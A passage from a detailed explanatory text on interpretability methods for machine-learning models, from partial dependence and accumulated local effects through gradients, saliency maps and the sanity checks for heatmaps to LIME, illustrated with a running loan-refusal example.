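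Like impurity-based importance, permutation importance does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output. Partial dependence plots, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced, add this information. The program sets one feature to the same value v in every case, runs the model, and averages the outputs:

partial dependence at v = (1 ÷ number of cases) × Σ model output for each case with the feature set to v

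Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. In the original loan example, the average score is 0.425 if nobody has debt and 0.225 if everybody does, so the average effect of debt is −0.2.

Friedman used the plots to check whether models made sense. One model predicted income from 9,409 questionnaires that shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area filled out. The curve for age rose until ages 45 to 54 and then fell. Friedman found nothing surprising in the plots and took this as a sign that the model was reasonable. Another model estimated the titanium content of 13,317 garnets. A plot of two features at once showed that gallium made very little difference to the estimate when zirconium was at its lowest value, and vice versa.

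Partial dependence also creates impossible cases, because it gives every case the same value for a feature even when that value doesn't fit the case's other features. One alternative is to average the outputs only over cases that have that value. Friedman rejected this because the curve would then include the effects of other features. For example, if people with higher incomes also tend to have longer credit histories, a curve for income would partly show the effect of credit history.

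Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, avoids both problems with accumulated local effects. Suppose income were an amount of money instead of a yes-or-no feature. The program would divide it into narrow ranges, such as 40,000 to 45,000 dollars. For each applicant in that range, it would run the model once with an income of 40,000 and once with 45,000, and record the difference. It would average these differences within each range and add up the averages from the lowest range upwards:

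accumulated effect at v = Σ average of (output at the top of the range − output at the bottom), over all ranges up to v

Finally, it would shift the curve so that its average is zero. Every altered applicant stays close to a real one, and each difference comes from a single person, so that person's credit history does not distort it. But each part of the curve describes different people. The slope at high incomes comes only from high earners, so the curve does not show what would happen to a low earner whose income rose to that level.

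*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), which Apley co-wrote, applies accumulated local effects to importance scores and gives scientific discovery and model refinement as reasons to study a feature's effects. Turning the effect curves into a score is not straightforward. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two formulas of their own on Hooker and Mentch's simulation. One produced scores far from the correct conditional values, and the other scored the two correlated features as if they were independent.

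### One line for each case

All these curves are averages, which can hide effects that differ between cases. Friedman suggested plotting the curves of a few randomly chosen cases as a check. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) developed this check into a method called individual conditional expectation. For each case, the program varies one feature while keeping the others fixed, and draws the model's output as a line. The average of all the lines is the partial dependence curve.

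In a simulation of 1,000 cases, a feature had a slope of −5 for about half the cases and +5 for the rest, depending on the sign of another feature. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, which suggested that the feature did not matter, but the lines for individual cases formed a clear cross.

Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version of this in a random forest trained on the Boston data. On average, the age of the homes in a neighbourhood hardly affected the predicted price. But the individual lines rose with age in many neighbourhoods where homes had more rooms than the median, and fell in many where they had fewer. The lines can also include impossible combinations of feature values, so they mark each case's real value with a dot. A line is less reliable the further it extends from its dot.

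In the loan example, the plot for debt has eight lines. The four lines for applicants without an income are flat at 0.1. Two others fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and two fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The average effect is a fall of 0.2, but no single line falls by that amount. More data would not change that, so anyone who wants to know how debt affected the refused applicant's score has to run the model on her case.

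## Explaining one prediction by removing inputs or taking gradients

Before LIME appeared in 2016, several groups had explained single predictions by changing or removing an input and running the model again, and others had used gradients. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) traces the approach to expert systems. In 1992, for example, Suermondt measured how much removing one piece of evidence changed the conclusions of a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities.

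### Removing one feature

A trained model usually needs a value for every feature, so nobody can simply leave one out. Training a new model without the feature takes time and explains a different model. Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, instead averaged the prediction over the feature's possible values, with everything else about the case unchanged:

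contribution of a feature = output − Σ (share of cases with value v × output with the feature set to v)

In the loan example, each feature is 1 for half the applicants and 0 for the rest, so the average gives equal weight to the refused applicant's real value and the opposite value.

| Feature | Her score | Score with the opposite value | Average | Contribution | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
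| Stable income | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | +0.05 | +0.42 |
| Existing debt | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| No long credit history | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.81 |

Debt lowers her score by 0.4 compared with having no debt, but by only 0.2 compared with the average. Both figures are correct, and they differ because they use different baselines.

The last column is the logarithm of her score minus the logarithm of the average, with the score taken as a probability of approval. A contribution of −1 bit means her debt halves the estimated probability. ID3 also measured information in bits, but averaged it over all the training cases, while these figures apply to one person.

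Unlike an importance score, each contribution has a sign. But the contributions do not add up to the difference between her score and the average. They total −0.30, while her score is only 0.125 below the average of 0.325. Like permutation importance, the method also changes one feature at a time, which can produce combinations of features that no real person could have.

A more serious failure occurs when either of two features would be enough. Suppose another lender approves everyone who has a stable income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone leaves her approved, so both contributions are zero, even though she would be refused if she had neither. Shapley values avoid this by removing features in every combination.

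Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's method was model-agnostic. Supporters of such methods expected them to make machine learning easier to use in fields such as medicine and marketing, where the people using a model would not have built it.

### ExplainD, a display for users

Some models calculate their output by adding one term per feature, so their predictions can be explained without removing inputs. The terms themselves are the explanation, with perfect fidelity. *Visual Explanation of Evidence with Additive Classifiers* (Poulin et al., 2006) presents ExplainD, a graphical system for three models of this kind: naive Bayes, logistic regression and linear support vector machines.

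A naive Bayes classifier starts with the ratio of approvals to refusals in the training data. For each feature, it multiplies this ratio by how much more common the applicant's value is among approvals than among refusals. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. Trained on the eight rows of the lender's table, the classifier would make the same eight decisions as the lender's model. For the refused applicant, the sum is:

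| Evidence | Ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals to refusals overall | 3 ÷ 5 | −0.737 |
| Stable income | 1 ÷ 1/5 | +2.322 |
| Existing debt | 1/3 ÷ 3/5 | −0.848 |
| No long credit history | 1/3 ÷ 3/5 | −0.848 |
| Total | 0.926 | −0.111 |

The total is just below zero, so the classifier refuses her. ExplainD displayed this kind of evidence as a chart and let users see how a change to the data would affect the decision. Here, removing the debt would replace −0.848 with +0.737, raising the total to 1.474 and reversing the decision. In many cases, users could also trace a piece of evidence back to its source.

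The group ran ExplainD as part of Proteome Analyst, a public web tool that predicts the properties of proteins, so biologists could inspect the evidence for a single machine-learned prediction ten years before LIME. In a related report, *Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications*, Szafron, Greiner and colleagues justified the display on the grounds that training data often contain errors, so users may be reluctant to trust a predicted label blindly.

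The type of model was the limitation. A naive Bayes classifier gives debt the same −0.848 bits for every borrower, so it cannot represent a rule like the lender's, in which debt matters only for people with an income.

### Words whose removal changes the decision

A text classifier may have tens of thousands of features, one for each word in its vocabulary, so a list of every feature's contribution would be of little use to a reader. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost proposed explaining a prediction with a set of words whose removal from the document changes the predicted class, where removing only some of them does not.

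They tested this on a system that kept advertisements off web pages with adult content. Their data, 25,706 pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words, came from a firm that offered this service. One page's explanation contained six words, including "welcome", "enter" and "adult". Such sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, which accounted for "welcome", a word that had at first seemed out of place.

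A global explanation worked poorly on the same data. Martens and Provost trained a decision tree to imitate the classifier, but even with 327 nodes its fidelity was only 87%.

Trying every combination of words would take far too long, so their program searches selectively:

1. Remove each word on its own and record the class and the score. Any word that changes the class is an explanation.
2. Among the words that don't change the class, take the one whose removal moves the score furthest towards a change.
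3. Try that word together with each of the other words in the document.
4. Continue from the most promising combination found so far, and skip any that contains a complete explanation.

The first explanation the program finds is as small as possible for a linear model, but a smaller one may exist for other models. Martens and Provost tried an extra search for smaller ones, but it shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations and sometimes took two hours for a single one.

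A set of features can also explain a decision when either an income or a guarantor would be enough for approval. For an applicant with both, the explanation is the pair, because the lender would refuse her only if she lost both. For the applicant whom the first lender refused, the explanation is her debt. Her lack of a long history could not be part of the explanation, because the program only removes things that are present. Martens and Provost accepted this limitation and treated the question of why a page had not received a label as a separate problem, since often the page just contained none of the many word combinations that would have triggered the label.

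Martens and Provost intended the explanations for advertisers, who may ask why the system blocked a page; managers, who have to answer such questions and approve the system for use; and developers, who need to find its errors. The explanations revealed pages with wrong labels in the training data. Martens and Provost did not intend the method for credit scoring, where regulators often require a lender to be able to justify every decision a model could make before using the model.

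### Dividing a prediction along a tree's path

In a decision tree, the path to a prediction already shows how each test changed it. For the loan example's tree that tests income, then debt, then history, the prediction starts at 0.375 because three of the eight training cases are approvals. Among applicants with a stable income, the share of approvals is 0.75, so income contributes +0.375. Among those who also have debt, it is 0.5, so debt contributes −0.25. The last test leaves only the refused applicant, so the share falls to 0 and her lack of a long history contributes −0.5. The contributions add up exactly to the change from 0.375 to 0.

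The division depends on the order of the tests. In the equally good tree that tests history before debt, history contributes −0.25 and debt −0.5. In the early 2010s, researchers extended the method to random forests by averaging the contributions over all the trees. In a forest with equal numbers of these two trees, debt and history would contribute −0.375 each.

The path contributions use the same splits as the forest's importance scores, but only those on one applicant's path through each tree, so they can show that both features counted against her.

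### Gradients as explanations

Methods based on removal need a replacement value. A gradient needs none, because it concerns only tiny changes from a feature's current value. Baehrens and colleagues defined an explanation as the gradient of the predicted probability:

explanation for a feature = ∂(probability of the class) ÷ ∂(feature), calculated at the case in question

If the lender's formula also accepted values between 0 and 1, its gradient at the refused applicant's inputs would be +0.1 for income, −0.4 for debt and +0.3 for history. Under the removal method, history contributed −0.15. The signs differ because the gradient measures how a longer history would change her score, while removal measures how much her lack of history has already lowered it.

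The intended users were experts outside machine learning, such as chemists who have to decide how to modify a promising drug compound. Baehrens and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a substance causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular fragments as features. They calculated gradients for 4,512 other compounds and compared them with what toxicologists already knew. Nine of the ten fragments known to cause mutations mostly had positive gradients, and all five fragments known to counteract them had negative ones. The tenth mutation-causing fragment occurred in very few of the compounds.

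The experiment also showed why an average can be misleading. Epoxides, a group of ring-shaped fragments, usually make a compound more likely to cause mutations, but toxicologists have known since 1983 that steroids are an exception. The gradients for epoxides were positive in almost all non-steroids that contained them and slightly negative in almost all steroids that did.

This test compared the explanations with chemistry, so a good result required both a good model and a good explanation. It did not test whether chemists made better decisions with the gradients.

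Some models output only a label, which has no useful gradient. The lender's decision, unlike its score, does not change when the refused applicant's debt falls by a tiny amount. For such models, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a surrogate that estimates the probability of a class from the labels the model gives to nearby cases. In a test with handwritten digits, the surrogate agreed with the original model on 98% of the test images. For some images of a 2, the surrogate's gradient marked the missing strokes that would turn the digit into an 8. LIME's developers later compared their method with this one and with a version of Martens and Provost's.

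Gradients can also be zero when a model does output probabilities. This happens where the probability is at its maximum, even if a larger change to one feature would reverse the prediction. Baehrens and colleagues suggested examining the curvature there, which can identify the relevant feature but not the direction in which it matters. If the probability is flat over a whole region, the curvature is zero too.

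### Saliency maps for image networks

For images, the features are pixels, and a program can display their gradients as a second image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) did this for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image to detect patterns such as edges. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, and the last layer produces a score for each class.

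To make a saliency map, the program calculates the gradient of one class score with respect to every pixel. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the program takes the largest of the three gradients, ignoring their signs:

brightness of a pixel = largest |∂(class score) ÷ ∂(colour value)| among its three colour values

A bright pixel is one where a small change would alter the score a lot. It isn't necessarily evidence for the class, because the map leaves out the sign of the slope. In a map for "dog", a pixel can be bright whether darkening it would raise or lower the score. The same calculation for the refused applicant would give 0.1 for income, 0.4 for debt and 0.3 for history. History would look almost as bright as debt, although their slopes have opposite signs.

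Simonyan and colleagues studied what networks learn about how objects look, and they did not mention end users. They used the maps to locate objects in photographs without training the network on any locations. Because a map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, they extended the highlighted area to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. In a 2013 competition, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images, while the winner, which had learned from marked locations, failed on 29.9%. The maps therefore contained some information about where objects were, but a map can locate a dog well without showing what the network relied on to recognise it.

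### Occlusion, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients

**Occlusion** removes parts of an image to see which ones affect a prediction. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered different parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. If covering a region lowers the score for "dog", that region matters to the classification. They wanted to help developers, who otherwise had to improve networks by trial and error. Occlusion needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but it requires a separate run for each position of the cover. A 20-by-20 grid takes 400 runs, while a saliency map takes a single backward pass through the network. Occlusion also shares a weakness with single-feature removal. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering one may hardly change the score. The network may also react to the cover itself, because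 photographs seldom contain blank squares.

**Grad-CAM**, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each filter in that layer produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows where its pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to each number in the grid and averages these gradients to get one weight per filter. It then adds up the weighted activation maps and sets negative totals to zero:

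heatmap = max(0, Σ weight of filter × activation map of filter)

The resulting heatmap highlights regions where the network detected patterns that raise the score. It is blurry because the grid has far fewer cells than the image has pixels. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the heatmap by the result of guided backpropagation, a modified gradient calculation. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network and sets negative values to zero at each layer, which produces sharp pictures.

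**Integrated gradients**, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, deals with gradients that vanish once a network is nearly certain. The program starts from a baseline input, often a black image, and changes it in small steps into the real one. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in each feature:

attribution = (value − baseline value) × average gradient on the straight line from baseline to input

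The attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs. For the refused applicant, with a baseline of no income, no debt and no long history, income gets +0.3, debt −0.2 and history 0. These add up to 0.1, the difference between her score of 0.2 and the baseline's 0.1. History gets 0 because neither she nor the baseline has a long history. If the baseline is instead an applicant with an income, no debt and a long history, who scores 0.9, income gets 0, debt −0.4 and history −0.3. Both sets of attributions are correct, but only the second shows what separates her from a successful applicant. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels always get an attribution of 0, even if the network relies on them.

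### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

Researchers often judged heatmaps by eye, and a map that traces the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an edge detector can produce a very similar picture. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model, so its output cannot explain what a model has learned.

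"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on the learning should change. The other test shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new network to memorise them. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the heatmaps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

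Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on networks for photographs, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They compared the maps by eye and with several measures of similarity, including whether the same pixels ranked highest. Randomising the weights had these effects:

| Method | Change in the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed clearly |
| Grad-CAM | Changed clearly |
| Integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object's outline stayed visible |
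| Gradient multiplied by the input | Signs changed, but the object's outline stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Barely changed |

The label test gave similar results. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, and so did the maps of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence after the network had learned random labels. With integrated gradients, the signs changed but the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a real explanation.

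The outlines remain partly because integrated gradients and the simpler gradient-times-input method both multiply gradients by pixel values. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the digit stands out whatever the gradient is.

Adebayo and colleagues found another cause in a small network with one convolutional filter. Its gradient at each pixel depends only on which neighbouring positions activate the filter. This pattern is the same throughout an area of uniform colour but changes at an edge. Even untrained, such a network can therefore produce a map that looks like a line drawing. They suspected that something similar happens in deeper networks.

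A heatmap that stays the same when the model changes cannot help a developer find a fault in the model. A doctor or loan officer is worse off, because they usually cannot randomise the weights to check for this and can only judge the heatmap by how plausible it looks.

### Replies to the test, and where heatmaps stand

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) presents evidence that the weight test's results depend on the images. If an image contains one object on an empty background, trained and untrained networks may give similar maps because there is nothing else to highlight. The experiments therefore used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to identify the digit and another the shape, so the researchers knew which object each map should highlight.

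Under these conditions, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Both therefore passed this version of the test, which gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient. The result weakens the case against using guided backpropagation to locate the relevant object. But it does not invalidate the original finding that, on ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the network's weights did.

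The original test is still in use. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, repeats the finding that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the model's weights and concludes that they cannot effectively help users understand a model. *SUNY* (2023) introduces a heatmap method for convolutional networks and reports that the method passed the test because its maps changed significantly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, an image classifier designed to show which patches of an image matter. Its maps from before and after randomisation had little in common, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

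Passing this test rules out only one kind of failure and does not show that a heatmap explains the prediction. A pattern of random dots generated from a network's weights would also change completely when the weights changed, so it would pass without explaining anything. Images with a known relevant object provide stronger evidence, but researchers can build them only for artificial tasks. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows what the correct heatmap would look like. Dhar and colleagues (2025) recommend gradient-based methods mainly for developers and auditors. That makes sense because those readers can at least change the model or the image and check whether the heatmap responds.

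## How LIME explains one prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides parts of an input in thousands of random combinations, runs the model on each one, and fits a short linear formula to the outputs. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Covering one patch of a photograph, by contrast, shows how much that patch matters while everything else stays visible. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Knab, Marton and colleagues counted more than 21,000 papers citing it by January 2025 in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025).

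### Trust in a prediction and trust in a model

Ribeiro and colleagues argued that people will not use a model they do not trust. They distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use.

"Why Should I Trust You?" illustrates trust in a prediction with a doctor whose program predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for the flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this list with what she knows about the disease and then accept or reject the prediction. MYCIN's designers added WHY and HOW for the same kind of user.

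People who build or choose a model usually decide whether to trust it by its accuracy on held-out cases, which are labelled cases kept out of the training data. This accuracy can be misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome in both the training and the validation data. A model that used the ID would look accurate but fail on new patients. The mistake is hard to find in the raw data, but an explanation would list the ID among the reasons for a prediction.

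An explanation can also give a developer a reason to choose the less accurate of two models. The developer of a recommendation system may know that clickbait drives readers away in the long run, and so choose a model that gives little weight to signs of clickbait, even if using them would improve measured accuracy.

Both kinds of trust concern someone who uses or deploys a model. The refused loan applicant does neither, so the paper's aims cover her only indirectly.

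Ribeiro and colleagues also required explanations to suit the reader's limits, so LIME caps their length. They suggested that the cap could depend on how much a particular reader can handle. The items in an explanation must also mean something to the reader, even if the model uses other features. For example, many text models turn each word into a word embedding, a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, but LIME can still explain their predictions in terms of words.

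### The procedure

LIME works through these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text, patches of an image or values in a row of a table.
2. Make an altered version of the input by switching off some of the parts at random. Switching off a word deletes it, and switching off a patch paints it grey.
3. Run the model on the altered version and record the output.
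4. Calculate how close the altered version is to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times.
6. Select the K parts that best account for the outputs, where K is the maximum length of the explanation.
7. Fit a linear formula to the outputs, using only these K parts and giving closer versions more influence.
8. Show the weight of each part as a bar or a highlight, with one colour for parts that raise the output and another for parts that lower it.

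*LIME*, an April 2016 blog post by the method's developers, illustrates the sampling with the sentence "I hate this movie". The altered versions include "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie". The classifier's vocabulary may contain thousands of words, but for sentences close to this one, only "hate" is likely to affect the output. If the output changes whenever "hate" is missing and hardly changes otherwise, the formula gives nearly all the weight to that word.

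For step 6, Ribeiro and colleagues used Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights. When the penalty is high, every weight is zero. As the penalty falls, parts get nonzero weights one after another, and LIME keeps the first K. The penalty also makes the weights too small, so LIME recalculates them without it in step 7.

### The objective and its symbols

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for a surrogate that imitates the model well near one input and is still short enough to read:

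ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model, and Ω measures how complex the surrogate is. For L, Ribeiro and colleagues used a weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The closeness πₓ(z) comes from an exponential kernel, a function that falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

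| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the input whose prediction LIME explains |
| z′ | a list of ones and zeros that records which parts are on and which are off in an altered version |
| z | the same altered version in the form that the model reads |
| f(z) | the model's output for the altered version |
| g(z′) | the surrogate's output for the altered version |
| G | the set of surrogates that LIME may choose from, here all linear formulas |
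| ξ(x) | the explanation, which is the surrogate that LIME chooses |
| Σ | the sum over all altered versions |
| πₓ(z) | the closeness of the altered version to x |
| D(x, z) | the distance between x and the altered version |
| σ | the kernel width, which sets how quickly closeness falls with distance |
| Ω(g) | 0 if the surrogate uses at most K parts, and infinite if it uses more |

The squared difference is the surrogate's error on one altered version. Multiplying it by the closeness makes an error on a near-copy of the input count more than the same error on a version with almost everything removed. Suppose the squared distance between two loan applicants is the number of features in which they differ, and σ is 1. An applicant who differs from the refused one in one feature then has a closeness of 0.37, and one who differs in all three has 0.05.

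The objective also allows G to contain small decision trees, with depth as the measure of complexity, or lists of rules. Ribeiro and colleagues used only linear formulas in their experiments.

### The refused applicant

In the loan example, the parts are the three entries in the refused applicant's file: a stable income, an existing debt and no long credit history. Switching a part off flips that feature to its other value. Three parts can only produce eight versions, so there is no need to sample. If all eight count equally, each weight is the average score with the part on minus the average score with the part off:

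- stable income: 0.55 − 0.10 = +0.45
- existing debt: 0.225 − 0.425 = −0.20
- no long credit history: 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15

The complete surrogate also has a starting value of 0.275, which applies when all three parts are off. A user would normally see only the weights:

**Application refused. Score: 0.20. Required for approval: 0.50.**

| Entry in the file | Effect on the score | |
|---|---|---|
| Stable income | +0.45 | █████████ for approval |
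| Existing debt | −0.20 | ████ against approval |
| No long credit history | −0.15 | ███ against approval |

The display correctly shows the sign of each effect and ranks her debt above her lack of a long history. But parts of it could confuse her. The longest bar on the notice of refusal is in her favour, and the three effects add up to +0.10. Adding the starting value gives the surrogate's score for her, 0.375, which is almost twice the model's actual score of 0.2.

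The −0.20 for debt is the average effect from the partial dependence plot, whereas her own debt lowers her prediction by 0.4. If all eight versions count equally, every applicant gets weights of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.15, and only the signs depend on the person. Such an explanation is local only because the kernel gives more influence to versions that resemble the applicant.

A shorter explanation would be easier to read but less useful to her. With K = 2, LIME would drop her credit history because it has the smallest weight. A long history would have raised her score to 0.5 without any other change, so LIME would be omitting one of the two entries that could have got her the loan.

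### Atheism, Christianity and the word "Posting"

In its best-known use on text, LIME revealed a fault in a classifier that seemed to work well. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet discussion group posts that researchers often use to compare text classifiers. The classifier labeled 94% of the held-out messages correctly.

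LIME displays the most heavily weighted words in a bar chart, in green if they count towards Christianity and in magenta if they count towards atheism. It also shows the message beside the chart, with the same words highlighted in the same colours.

For one message, the words behind the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so accuracy on them could not reveal the problem. Deleting the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

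To find out how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject. On these pages the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time, when guessing would have achieved about 50%. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand:

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
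| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who compared the two versions by held-out accuracy would choose the worse one. The explanation of a single message suggested what to look for, but it did not prove that the classifier was at fault, since "Posting" might have mattered only in that message. The word counts and the web pages confirmed that it was.

Anyone who can run the model can also test the weights. In the 2016 blog post, a random forest gave one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME gave the words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. If these weights are right, deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. LIME's developers report that the forest's output was close to 0.31.

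The loan explanation fails the same test. According to its weights, removing the applicant's debt would raise her score from 0.2 to 0.4, and the lender would still refuse her. But the model would score her at 0.6, and the lender would approve her.

The released software handles text slightly differently from the paper's general description. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) explains that the program first draws a random number of words to delete and then chooses the words. It treats all occurrences of a word as one part, so if "good" appears ten times, all ten disappear together. LIME's documentation describes an option that treats each position separately, for classifiers that take word order into account. By default, the program makes 5,000 altered versions of the text.

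Closeness depends only on the share of distinct words that the program has deleted. With the default settings, closeness is 0.98 when a tenth of them are deleted, 0.50 when half are, and 0.02 when nine tenths are.

A display can fail even when the weights are right. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) measures and corrects how LIME and SHAP displays render right-to-left languages.

### Patches of an image

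Readers can't interpret a single pixel, so LIME first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction by the method's developers, illustrates this with a picture of a tree frog. The program turns random superpixels grey, records the probability the network assigns to "tree frog" each time, and fits the linear formula. It then greys out everything except the superpixels with the highest positive weights, which mainly show the frog's face.

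The network also gave some probability to "pool table" and "balloon". LIME can explain each class separately, and for "pool table" it highlighted the frog's eyes and hands, which look a little like billiard balls on green cloth.

In another example, Google's Inception network classified a picture of an acoustic guitar as "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, against 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that this increases trust in the network, because even its mistake was reasonable. But they relied on the highlighted region looking sensible to people, and the tests of heatmaps later showed that a region can look sensible without reflecting what a network has learned.

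*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the software's default settings. The program makes 1,000 altered images, in which each superpixel has an even chance of being shown or hidden. It fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour rather than grey. The display shows the five superpixels with the highest positive weights, and a user can also ask to see the negative ones in a different colour.

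Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, if the kernel is very wide, the weight of a superpixel approaches a simple value:

weight = 2 × (average output with the superpixel visible − average output overall)

The same rule gives the refused applicant's weight for income, since 2 × (0.55 − 0.325) = 0.45. It also shows a weakness of filling superpixels with their average colour. If a superpixel is almost uniform, such as a patch of clear sky, hiding it barely changes the image, so its weight will be close to zero even if the network relies on it. Integrated gradients have a similar weakness with black pixels.

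Splitting an object into several superpixels also affects the weights. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector that returns 1 if every pixel in a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1. If the shape extends over four superpixels, each gets a weight of about 0.125, although hiding any one of them would still reduce the output to 0. An object split across many superpixels can therefore look less important than it is.

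Garreau and Mardaoui found that when a model responds smoothly to its inputs, LIME's weight for a superpixel is close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. For these models, LIME therefore gives roughly the same explanation as integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the network's internals.

### Rows of a table

A word or image patch can be absent, but a numerical feature such as an applicant's income always has a value. The released software therefore divides each numerical feature into ranges, by default quartiles, which each contain a quarter of the training cases. A feature counts as on when its altered value falls in the same range as the original value. The explanation then refers to that range, for example "income between 40,000 and 55,000".

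*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the program makes an altered case. For each numeric feature, it picks one of the four ranges at random and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the range's limits. The curve's mean and spread come from the training cases in that range. For a feature with categories, such as occupation, the program draws a category according to how common it is in the training data. It draws each feature separately, so, like permutation importance, it can combine values that never occur together.

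On average, an altered case matches the original on only a quarter of its numerical features. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that the samples therefore resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, and that the closeness weighting has to compensate. With the default kernel width that Garreau and von Luxburg report, the weighting compensates only modestly, because a case that falls in a different range on every feature still counts about half as much as one that matches on all of them.

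The ranges also make explanations less individual. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, apart from random variation in the sampling, an explanation depends only on which ranges a case falls into. If two borrowers earn $41,000 and $54,000 and fall into the same range for income and every other feature, they receive essentially the same explanation, even if the model gives them very different scores. This may be acceptable to the developer of a credit model, but a borrower would reasonably expect an explanation of her own case.

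Researchers have found that if the model ignores a feature, LIME correctly gives that feature a weight of zero, apart from random variation. If the model is a linear formula, LIME's weights are proportional to the formula's coefficients.

The software uses Lasso only if the user asks for it. Otherwise, for explanations of up to six parts, it adds parts to the formula one at a time. For longer explanations, it fits a formula with all the parts and keeps those with the largest weights. It then calculates the final weights with ridge regression, which slightly penalises large weights. Garreau and von Luxburg report that with thousands of altered cases, the result is practically the same as without a penalty.

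Knab and colleagues give the example of a young woman on the Titanic. The display shows her sex and age as the main influences on her predicted probability of survival.

### A few explanations to represent a whole model

One explanation may be enough to decide whether to act on a prediction, but not to judge a model, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing a developer several. Because people have limited time, an algorithm called submodular pick chooses which explanations to show within a budget B, the number the reader is willing to look at. It is designed to pick explanations that contain important features and do not repeat each other.

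The program first explains a large number of cases and puts the weights into a table W, with one row per case and one column per feature. It ignores the signs. For text, the importance of a feature j is the square root of its column's total:

Iⱼ = √(Σ Wᵢⱼ), summed over all cases i

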